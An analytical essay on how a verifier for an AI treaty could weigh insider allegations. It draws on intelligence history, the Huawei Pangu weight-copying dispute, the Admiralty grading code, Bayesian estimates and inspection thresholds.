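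### Hussein Kamel's two claims

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they hurried to make their own disclosures first. They admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. On August 20 they led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm and said Kamel had hidden them there.

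UN inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman two days later. By then his defection had produced its most famous results, which the inspectors could check against documents. He told them he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons, and that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons, though it had kept some designs and equipment.

President Bush in October 2002 and Powell in February 2003 both cited Kamel's defection as the event that had forced Iraq to admit what it was hiding, but neither mentioned that he had also said the weapons were gone. Newsweek reported that statement shortly before the invasion, and a CIA spokesman called the story untrue. The UN's notes of the interview soon became public and showed that Newsweek was right.

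The inspectors had reasons to doubt Kamel. He had helped to run the concealment, and Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, without keeping adequate records. But if his claim was true, there should be remains. In early 2003 Iraq dug up whole bombs and fragments at a site where it said it had destroyed germ bombs. Blix told the Security Council that, at best, the work could establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there. It could not establish how much germ agent Iraq had made. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that it also appeared to have destroyed its germ weapons.

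Kamel was largely right on both counts. Officials accepted the claim that fitted their beliefs and discounted the other, when they should have tested both. An AI verifier would find the second kind of claim even harder to test. If the engineer says that her employer trained a banned model and then deleted it, there would be no physical remains to dig up.

### The group that publicised Natanz

At a press conference in Washington in August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The group mistakenly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, although Iran International's *Exiled opposition group says Iran hid nuclear weapons hub in desert* credits it with revealing Natanz as a uranium enrichment plant. In December 2002, analysts in Washington used commercial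 satellite images to work out that the plant was probably for enrichment, and in February 2003 IAEA inspectors saw centrifuges there, the machines that enrich uranium.

It is not clear how the group knew. Carnegie Endowment (2013) suggested that the group might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies that were hunting for Iranian sites. If so, a verifier who asked one of those agencies to confirm the group's report might hear from the same source twice. Carnegie also noted that the group's latest allegation did not identify any specific nuclear purpose for the site. An allegation that vague is almost impossible to refute because it makes hardly any predictions.

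In February 2015 the group made a more specific allegation, that Iran had been enriching uranium with two types of advanced centrifuge since 2008 at "Lavizan-3", a site deep under the suburbs of Tehran (The Washington Times, 2015). Iran said the site was a factory for identity documents. In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter, 2015), a doctoral student set out what satellite images should have shown if the group were right.

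- Heavy power use should have required a substation or high-voltage lines, but there were none.
- Warm air from an underground plant should have melted patches of snow, but the winter images showed no such patches.
- Lorries should have needed a way in to deliver uranium. Baxter saw no suitable tunnel, and not one vehicle on the grounds in more than a dozen images over ten years.
- Digging out the plant should have disturbed the ground above it, which had not changed since 2004.

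Some of these tests are stronger than others. The missing substation is weak evidence against the allegation because centrifuges use little electricity. A thousand advanced machines might average less than 100 kilowatts, which an ordinary city connection could supply. Twenty thousand AI chips would use several hundred times as much, so a missing substation would be very strong evidence against an allegation about them. A small laboratory might also need few deliveries and leave little trace in the snow. The undisturbed ground is stronger evidence because the group had described a large underground facility, which would have required digging.

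The group had also noted that Iran's atomic energy organisation had premises nearby and that the site had a heavy door, supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation. The premises were real but would have been there whether or not the allegation was true. As for the door, Baxter pointed out that a couple of sheets of paper would stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who published the analysis, and Paul-Anton Krüger found a recent visitor to the site, who confirmed that it made identity documents. The visitor might not have seen every room, but the account agreed with the images and came from a different source.

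The group was right about Natanz and wrong about Lavizan-3, so its record could not settle whether its next claim was true. In May 2025 it alleged that Iran was working on nuclear weapons at another site, in Semnan province. Iran's UN mission called this fabricated and accused the group of feeding fake reports to Western intelligence services, according to Iran International's *Iran rejects Fox News report on alleged nuclear site as 'fabricated'* (2025). PJ Media (2025), a partisan American site, reported that the group's own spokesman acknowledged that the satellite images did not immediately show the alleged work. The images confirmed that the site existed, but Iran could be using it for something other than nuclear weapons work.

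Outside analysts also make mistakes with satellite images. Some found suspicious activity at Sanjarian, another Iranian site, and an Iranian official replied that the vehicles in the images belonged to a television crew. In *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, the Institute for Science and International Security acknowledged a misinterpretation but accused people of exploiting it to cover up Iran's past weapons work. Showing that the vehicles were innocent removes one piece of evidence about Sanjarian but does not clear the site.

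### The "alleged studies" on Iran

In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents that reportedly came from an Iranian laptop. They described projects to convert uranium, test explosives and detonators, and fit a new, apparently nuclear payload into the nose of a missile. The agency called these projects the "alleged studies" and spent the next ten years trying to find out whether they had happened.

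Iran said the documents were forgeries. In 2008 it sent a 117-page reply, objecting that the agency had mostly electronic copies, without originals or the security markings that secret papers should carry. The countries that supplied the material would not let the agency give Iran copies of much of it, so Iran could fairly complain that it had to answer documents it could not examine. Gareth Porter, an American journalist, argued that the missile drawings showed an old nose cone that Iran was already replacing. Another document, a graph of a simulated nuclear explosion leaked to the Associated Press in 2012, contained a large mathematical error.

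None of these objections is decisive. Leaked files are often copies, a secret project may work from old drawings, and real scientists make mistakes. But the IAEA had learned from the Niger papers what forged evidence could look like, and ElBaradei was cautious about these documents.

On the other side, the agency said in 2008 that the information came from several countries and periods and was detailed and broadly consistent. By 2011 more than ten states had contributed, and the agency had added its own interviews and research. But Curveball's reports were also detailed, and ten states can pass on material from one source, so this argument depends on whether the agency knew where each state got its information. Iran also accepted that some of the names and facts were correct, but said the work was for civilian purposes or conventional weapons. This was only weak evidence of authenticity,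 because a competent forger would have used real names.

In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. A reader's comment beneath Arms Control Law's *Technical and Diplomatic Analysis of the IAEA PMD Report* (2015) quotes the agency's further findings that the work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and that there were no credible signs that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. The agency reached these conclusions without having to prove that every page was genuine.

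Better tests became possible after Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. Iran called those fake too, and Israel had a motive to exaggerate. But Israel also named another warehouse, at Turquzabad, where it said Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material. When IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019, they found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. They later found uranium at other undeclared sites. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated some of the sites. An intelligence service could do that, but planting uranium is much harder than forging documents.

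The uranium supports the claim that Iran had a hidden programme, but it does not show that the missile drawings from the laptop are genuine. False pages could still be mixed in with true ones.

### The Pangu dispute

The closest case to an insider allegation about AI that outsiders could test was about copying a model, not violating a treaty. On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei said it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from its Chinese rival Alibaba.

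The group compared the two models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and described the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with four tables of weights for "attention", the mechanism that relates words to one another. The group measured how widely the numbers in each table varied, plotted the results layer by layer, and compared the curves for different models. A correlation of 1 would mean two curves had exactly the same shape. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a set of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

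The method also found strong similarities between models whose makers openly said that one came from the other. One of these was a model that Alibaba had expanded from a smaller one, as allegedly happened with Pangu. But the twelve models make only 66 pairs, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. The 0.927 score is therefore good reason to suspect copying, but is not enough by itself to conclude that it happened. *LLM Fingerprint*, the group's online follow-up, reported another close match in a set of small adjustments that were distinctive to Qwen models at the time. These adjustments are a separate feature of the model, but the same people chose and measured them.

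The analyst's identity was doubtful. Zhang (2025) reports that the analyst, who was unnamed, claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. This would be a serious problem for an insider's testimony, but it matters much less here because Huawei had published the weights and anyone with the skill could repeat the calculation.

Nobody settled the matter. In February 2026, a revision of *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) still listed Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin". *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recalls that someone took down the group's GitHub repository and that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. The paper's own tool produced no false positives in 107 comparisons of unrelated models and found the right parent for all 13 derived ones, but it is allowed to report only that weights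 are "statistically consistent" with copying. Other studies give reason for such caution. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) warns that existing methods are open to false claims or often flag models that were not copied, and *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that one earlier method gave two unrelated models a perfect similarity score.

By July 6 an anonymous insider had joined the dispute. In *盘古之殇* (hw-whistleblower, 2025), a self-described employee of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab offered details as proof of identity. The writer named the lab's managers and the internal code names of its teams, and described weeks away from home at the company's Suzhou offices, where Saturday work came with afternoon tea and, once, crayfish. If colleagues confirmed these details, it would show that the writer probably worked there or knew someone who did. It would not show whether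 Huawei had trained the model honestly, because the details could be true either way.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* summarises the allegation that one Huawei team had repeatedly taken other companies' weights and presented the results as its own. The person making the allegation had heard from colleagues that the team tried to remove the traces of Qwen, so those colleagues are the source for this claim. HonestAGI had already accused Huawei of copying Qwen, so a fabricator could have read about that accusation and repeated it.

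Two of the writer's other claims would make better tests. The writer said that the same team had also used weights from DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, for a model with 718 billion parameters, and that a different team had honestly trained a model with 135 billion. A neutral examiner with all the weights could check whether the 718-billion model resembled DeepSeek's and whether the 135-billion model resembled no other developer's. An outsider who had only read about the Qwen comparison would have been unlikely to guess both correctly.

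Huawei's denial was also specific enough to test. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. That reuse could explain one piece of evidence against the lab, a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's published software. Reusing code is common and does not require copying weights. Neither the denial nor the notice could show where the weights came from.

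Huawei could have offered better evidence by sharing copies of its model saved during training, which developers usually keep. A model trained from scratch begins as random numbers, so its earliest copies should not resemble Qwen. If Huawei had started from Qwen, the resemblance should be strongest at the beginning and fade with training. A treaty could require developers to deposit hashes of these copies as they make them, as well as hashes of their logs.

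The same comparison could expose a lie about the size of a training run. A company caught with an undeclared model might say that it had only made small changes to a permitted one, which takes little computing. If the weights did not resemble the permitted model's, that claim would probably be false. But Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the comparison cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the weights will show no link between the two.

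## Grading the source and estimating the probability

After the verifier has interviewed the engineer, examined her files and looked for outside evidence, the findings may conflict. For example, her job may be real and the power readings consistent with training, but the memo doubtful. Someone has to combine these findings into a judgment that governments can understand and challenge. Intelligence services often start by grading the source and the information separately.

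### The Admiralty code

The system is called the Admiralty code because British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*). NATO also uses it. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number. The definitions here are shortened from *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

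| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: other independent sources agree |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, and fits some other information |
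| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, but has been right before | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of wrong information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Under NATO's instructions, officers grade the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) independently, because either can be high when the other is low. Grading them independently also prevents double counting. The Americans validated Curveball by the credibility of his reports, so the number in effect determined the letter. A reader who saw two good grades would have counted two reasons to believe him when there was only one.

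The letter grades for source reliability don't suit insiders well. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) quotes a US Army manual that requires an F for any source who has not reported before, and adds that an F does not necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy. Almost every engineer who reported a treaty violation would get an F, whether the verifier had confirmed her job or she had refused to give her name. A hurried reader could also mistake F for the worst grade because it comes after E.

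A more serious flaw is that the numbers can favor a planted report over new information from an insider. If the engineer reports a project that nobody else has heard of, the definitions give her information a 4, "doubtfully true", because there is nothing to compare it with. An older NATO standard would give it a 6. Yet a verifier needs insiders precisely for reports like hers. A planted report that a rival wrote to match the verifier's existing suspicions would get a 2.

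### How officers use the grades

In the 1960s, researchers collected 695 pairs of grades from American intelligence officers on field exercises. Icard reports that 87% of the pairs were A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6, and that B2 alone made up 75%. With so many reports graded B2, the grade didn't help anyone choose between them. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible pairs. Some matching is natural because reliable sources tend to send true reports, but these officers probably weren't judging the source and the report separately.

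In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow chart that took them through the decision did not improve their grading.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied how readers interpreted the grades. The 37 participants were US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, and they did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they compared two reports that predicted attacks on different camps, one with the better letter and the other with the better number. The captains believed the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

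They also estimated the chance that a report with each pair of grades was true. On average, one step down in the number lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points, while one step down in the letter lowered it by 7. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source about a 75% chance of being true, but an improbable report from a completely reliable source less than 40%. Samet thought this made sense, because officers usually want to know about a source's reliability only to judge the report. Giving the number more weight is risky with planted reports, though, because a planter can get a good number by studying what the verifier already believes.

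The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the pairs of grades, but not on how likely a report with each grade was to be true. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance and others 80%, and their readings of "possibly true" had the same range. Only ten of the 37 treated the letter and the number as independent. The study had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the wider group may have been more confused than these results suggest.

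Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found that intelligence analysts asked twice about the same pair of grades answered less consistently when the grades conflicted, as in A5, than when they agreed, as in A1. Kelly and colleagues did not find this pattern when they tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. They concluded that the earlier study's scoring formula had probably produced it by exaggerating differences between middling answers. With their own formula, moderately conflicting pairs got the most consistent answers in both their data and the earlier data. But their formula slightly penalises extreme answers, and they consider the question open.

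Two of their other results are more useful to a verifier. Analysts and untrained members of the public used the grades in similar ways, so a course on the code may not achieve much. Analysts also gave the letter more weight than the number when they judged how trustworthy a piece of information was, but not when they judged how likely it was to be accurate. The verifier's forms should therefore ask how likely the allegation is to be true, and avoid the word "trustworthy".

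### Proposed replacements

Samet suggested replacing the pair of grades with a single number, the likelihood that the report is true given everything known about the source and the subject. The agency would still record how often each source had been right, to help it manage its sources. NATO analysts had already pointed out in 1970 that numbers would mean the same in every language, which would be an advantage for an international verifier.

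Icard would keep both judgments, but the officer would first decide how credible the message is, then adjust that rating up or down according to the source's reliability. Because officers tend to use about three levels of each scale, Icard also groups the results into nine types of message, each combining an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content.

The category for true content from a dishonest source would be useful, because planted reports usually contain some true details. But a government could not tell from the nine labels how likely the allegation is. Kelly and colleagues mention two more proposals, both from Irwin and Mandel, who drew up a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves about each piece of information and later suggested combining several people's judgments. Both take few resources and would work with any scale.

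A single probability and a few sentences on the results of the checks on the engineer would be more useful to a verifier than an Admiralty code grade. The sentences could include the facts that she does manage the cluster and has never reported before, which a grade of F would not show.

### Bayes' rule and 100 reports

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the allegation were true with how often it would appear anyway:

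P(true | evidence) = P(evidence | true) × P(true) ÷ P(evidence)

P(true) is the probability before seeing the evidence, called the prior, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has received 100 reports, of which 10 are true, 60 are honest mistakes and 30 are planted. Convincing inside detail appears in 80% of the true reports, 10% of the mistaken ones and 70% of the planted ones. The verifier then runs an independent check, such as looking for the sudden drops in power use that a training run would cause. This check finds supporting evidence for 70% of the true reports, 5% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the planted ones.

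| | True | Mistaken | Planted | Total | Chance that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 | 10% |
| Those with convincing detail | 8 | 6 | 21 | 35 | 23% |
| Those that also pass the check | 5.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 8 | 70% |

Detail more than doubles the chance that a report is true, but only because it rules out most honest mistakes. It barely helps distinguish true reports from planted ones, which make up 60% of detailed reports, compared with 30% of all reports. Similarly, Curveball's technical detail should have made the CIA's analysts more confident that he had not simply misunderstood something, but only slightly more confident that he wasn't lying.

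The independent check is more useful because the planter writes the report but doesn't usually control the electricity meter. If a detailed report fails the check, the chance that it is true drops from 23% to about 9%. Some chance remains because the company may have hidden the evidence. But a planter who foresees the check can spoil it. If the planter knows of a harmless job that causes the same drops in power and builds the story around it, 60% of planted reports might pass. Passing would then raise the probability only to 30%.

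The answer also depends on the starting mix of reports. The next table keeps the original success rates and changes only the mix.

| True, mistaken and planted reports | Chance of being true with detail | After passing the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 85 and 5 | 40% | 88% |
| 10, 60 and 30 | 23% | 70% |
| 10, 30 and 60 | 15% | 56% |
| 2, 68 and 30 | 5% | 31% |

A verifier that doesn't know which row applies should give the range of probabilities, not a single figure such as 70%, and explain which assumption causes most of the spread.

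### Four reports with one origin

Bayes' rule can also show how much circular reporting inflates a probability estimate. Suppose an allegation starts with a 10% probability of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a report from a new source triples the odds. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, giving 81 to 9, or 90%. If all four came from the same person, the verifier should triple the odds only once, to 3 to 9, or 25%.

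The verifier often won't know whether the reports share an origin. It is tempting to think that if a shared origin is unlikely, the answer must still be close to 90%, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose an independent source would send such a report 30% of the time if the allegation were true and 10% of the time if it were false, which is where the tripling comes from. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that all four sources are repeating one person, and that they pass on whatever that person claims. The chance of receiving all four reports is then

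- 0.9 × 0.3^4 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.037 if the allegation is true
- 0.9 × 0.1^4 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.010 if it is false.

The first figure is about 3.7 times the second, so the odds become 3.7 to 9 and the probability is only 29%. Four independent sources would all send the same false report one time in 10,000, but if three of them were repeating the fourth, it would happen one time in ten. Four matching reports therefore suggest that the sources may be connected, and tracing where each got its information may be more useful than finding a fifth source.

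Readers can't do this calculation unless they know how many separate origins the reports have. Congress could not have done it for Iraq's mobile laboratories, because the 2002 estimate did not reveal that nearly all the reports came from Curveball. An AI verifier should state the number of separate origins, and should count two allied governments as one origin until it knows where each got its information.

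### Looking for real base rates

The starting figure of 10% is the hardest input to justify, because no one has a record of how reports of AI treaty violations turned out. The largest collection of comparable data concerns ordinary workplaces. NAVEX, a company that sells systems for reporting misconduct, has a database covering 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports from 2025, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026). NAVEX (2025) reported that investigators substantiated 42% of reports at public companies in North America, 43% in South America, 45% in Europe and 47% in the Asia-Pacific region.

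The rate varies far more by subject. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) puts it at 83% for reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, and at 56% for global trade. For complaints of retaliation, it was only 18% in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. The other 82% weren't necessarily false. Retaliation is harder to confirm than a blocked fire exit, because a manager who punishes someone for complaining will rarely put the reason in writing, and a secret training run would also be hard to confirm.

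Anonymous reports also need their own base rate, because investigators may be unable to ask the sender follow-up questions. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) analyses named and anonymous reporting separately, and an AI treaty verifier should do the same.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the allegations are often technical and go to an outside inspector. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. For 35 nuclear sites from January 2022 to June 2026, the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 426 allegations from outside the agency. *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026) lists 79 for the same sites and period, or roughly 19%. The rate was 11 out of 20 at River Bend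 in Louisiana and none out of 15 at Point Beach in Wisconsin. The share of allegations that were true may be higher, because some of the latest ones were probably still open and the 79 include only those that led the regulator to respond.

None of these rates carries over directly to an AI treaty. Workplace problems are common, but secret training runs over a treaty limit would probably be rare, so a report of one is less likely to be true to begin with. Foreign intelligence services have little reason to plant complaints about expenses or harassment. Workplace investigators can usually read the company's emails and question its staff, and NRC inspectors have legal access to the plants they regulate, but the treaty's verifier may have neither kind of access. A low confirmation rate could therefore mean that most of the reports it received were false or that it was bad at confirming true ones.

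Filtering also changes the rate. In the earlier sorting example, the question about the power failure raised the share of true reports from 1% to 31%. A verifier that has already used the question should start from 31% and not count the engineer's correct answer again.

The verifier could reasonably start with a wide range, perhaps 2% to 30%, and narrow it as cases close. It would have to record how each case ended, including the ones it could never resolve.

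### Objections to numbers

Many analysts dislike putting numbers on judgments like these. A figure of 70% looks like a measurement, but every input in the example above was invented. Ministers may remember the figure but not the assumptions behind it, and a wrong number could do more harm than admitting that we don't know.

Describing a probability in words leaves readers to supply their own numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described how his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be invaded in 1951. He had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent tried to tie such phrases to numbers, but according to the CIA's introduction to his essay, the effort did not prevail. The same person may also read a phrase differently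 depending on the context (Dhami, 2018).

Numerical estimates also let the verifier measure how accurate its analysts are. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means true and 0 means false. An analyst who says 70% scores 0.09 if the allegation proves true and 0.49 if it proves false, and a lower average over many cases is better. Samet warned that getting people to give accurate probabilities would be a formidable problem, and suggested training them with feedback on their results. The verifier will have few closed cases to learn from, so its analysts could practise on made-up files that mix true, mistaken and planted reports.

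The objection about politics is harder to answer. In the example, the detail and the check together multiply the odds by 21. An accuser who starts at 50% ends at 95%, while an accused state that starts at 1% ends at about 18%. Both have used Bayes' rule correctly, so each can say that the mathematics supports its position.

The verifier could publish the factor of 21 and let each government apply it to its own prior. That would help governments see whether they disagree about the evidence or only about their priors. But the factor also depends on a political judgment about what share of false reports are planted, and the accused state will say that its rivals plant most of them. The factor would be 112 if all false reports were honest mistakes and 8 if all were planted. With a factor of 8, a report with a 10% prior would reach only 47%.

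Verbal judgments involve the same disputes, but readers can't see them. The parties could settle the starting range and the assumed share of planted reports when they sign the agreement, before anyone knows who will be accused, and revise them every year or so as cases close. They would have to decide separately how high the probability must be to justify an inspection. A government that wanted different figures during a case would then have to explain what had changed.

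## Deciding whether to inspect

Once the verifier has a probability, it has to decide whether to act on it. An inspection that catches a real violation has a benefit, *B*, mainly because it can stop a dangerous training run. A needless inspection has a cost, *C*, because the company loses working time and the verifier loses credibility. If *p* is the probability of a violation, inspecting is worthwhile when

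*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of catching a violation is four times the harm of a needless inspection, then *B* = 4, *C* = 1 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the inspection would also expose secrets that a rival wants, *C* might rise to 2, and the threshold to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

The 33% figure assumes that leaked secrets matter only if the company is innocent, but a guilty company has legitimate secrets too. Counting their loss in both cases lowers *B* to 3 and raises the threshold to 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

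The formula also assumes that inspectors find every real violation. If they would find only half, and a fruitless visit costs 1 whether or not the company is guilty, the original threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. Missed violations are a serious problem at a data centre, where the operator can stop a job in minutes.

A report that passes the threshold may still not justify an immediate inspection. In the earlier example of 100 reports, 35 had convincing detail, and 8 of those (23%) were true. If each violation found counts as a gain of 4 and each needless inspection as a loss of 1, inspecting all 35 sites would bring a net gain of 8 × 4 − 27 = 5. If the verifier first looked for sudden drops in power use, it would inspect only 8 sites and find an average of 5.6 violations, for a net gain of 5.6 × 4 − 2.4 = 20. It would miss an average of 2.4 violations but avoid almost 25 needless inspections.

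Governments will disagree about *B*. Someone who thinks a single missed violation could kill everyone might set *B* at 1,000, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. Almost any report would then justify an inspection, including a planted one, and the verifier would use up its inspectors' time on false alarms. The parties may find it easier to agree on a threshold than on the values behind it.

### Steps short of a full inspection

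Some options cost less than entering a site and are worth using at lower probabilities of a violation. If checking a company's records costs 0.1 and would expose half of all real violations, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, because at 5% the expected benefit (5% × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1) equals the cost.

| Step | What the verifier could learn | What it could reveal about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
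| Ask the state for clarification | Whether its explanation fits the other evidence | That somebody has raised a concern, and what it is about |
| Check declarations and deposited hashes | Whether the company's records are complete and consistent | Nothing, unless the verifier has to ask for more files |
| Observe from outside | Power use, heat and deliveries | Nothing, if satellites or meters already collect the data |
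| Enter part of the site | What a sample of the chips is running | The building, and perhaps the hall |
| Inspect the whole site | Logs, code and the accounts of other staff | Much of her report, if inspectors go straight to what she described |

Asking for clarification warns the company, so if the engineer could be in danger, the verifier should first check the records it already holds and observe the site from outside.

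A badly worded clarification request could expose the insider. "Explain the training run in the two halls since March" would give her employer a short list of suspects. A request for the March logs of every hall at six sites would cover the same activity without narrowing the list as much. Before sending any request, the verifier should ask her which facts only she and a few colleagues know, and leave those out even if they are the most persuasive. It can instead cite its own evidence, such as an odd pattern in the electricity readings, which many people could have noticed and so does not point to her. The verifier need not say what made it look at the readings, but it shouldn't invent an explanation, which could discredit the whole case if it came out.

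### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA tried most of these steps with North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had extracted in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and the two did not match, as the IAEA's director general told the UN Security Council in 1993. The analysis suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times and had not declared all of it.

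The agency asked for explanations and operating records, and in September its officials paid informal visits to two sites. They dropped one after deciding it had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey military building, but satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Satellite pictures from that autumn also showed North Korea covering a suspected waste site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees.

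In late 1992 the IAEA asked for another informal visit because it thought this would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection, which it had never demanded at an undeclared site. When that failed, it formally requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993. The safeguards agreement, quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allowed one if the agency considered the state's information "not adequate" for it to do its job, so the agency did not have to show that a violation was likely. If the state disagreed, the agency's Board of Governors could demand action it judged "essential and urgent".

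North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what others told it about the sites. The Board demanded access on February 25. On March 12 North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. Nearly nine months after the first inconsistencies appeared, the IAEA still had no samples from the two sites it wanted to inspect.

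The informal steps had cleared one site with little effort and shown that the agency was not rushing to accuse anyone, but they also gave North Korea time to bury evidence. The IAEA could tolerate some delay because extracting a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is hard to hide. A training run leaves nothing comparable, so an AI treaty verifier should not let clarification last for months.

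The "not adequate" test would suit an AI agreement well. The verifier would use the engineer's report to choose which records to check. If the company could not produce logs that matched its deposited hashes, that failure would justify an inspection, and the verifier would not have to accuse the company of secret training.

### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory by applying to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. *Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says states "should" first try to clarify doubts, and gives the accused state ten days to answer. The requesting state can skip this step. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), which records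 a workshop of 28 experts, recommends consultation for minor doubts and a challenge inspection for serious ones.

The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed. The council can decide afterwards whether the accuser abused the right to request one.

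The request must give "all appropriate information" behind the concern, and the accused state receives a copy, which could expose an insider. In the workshop's fictional case, a worker told an American doctor that his factory was making gas weapons. The US request named the country, the airport, the size of the site, the suspected breaches and an observer, but did not mention the doctor or the worker. The observer could then give the inspectors more detail in confidence. A treaty on AI could split the information in the same way, though whoever decides on the request would need some other way to judge the insider's evidence.

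The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. *Part X* of the treaty's Verification Annex, on the same website, then gives the state up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site and another 72 to negotiate its boundary. The state must let them in within 108 hours of landing, and they can stay for 84 hours unless it agrees to more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) puts the maximum at 192 hours, or eight days, from landing to the end of the inspection.

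Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait and check lorries leaving the site, but they cannot search people or their private cars. This is a weakness even with chemicals, because someone could drive away with the paperwork. It would be worse with AI, because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model can take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb-sized drive, and the company could also send them over the internet. An AI treaty would have to cover network connections as well as exits.

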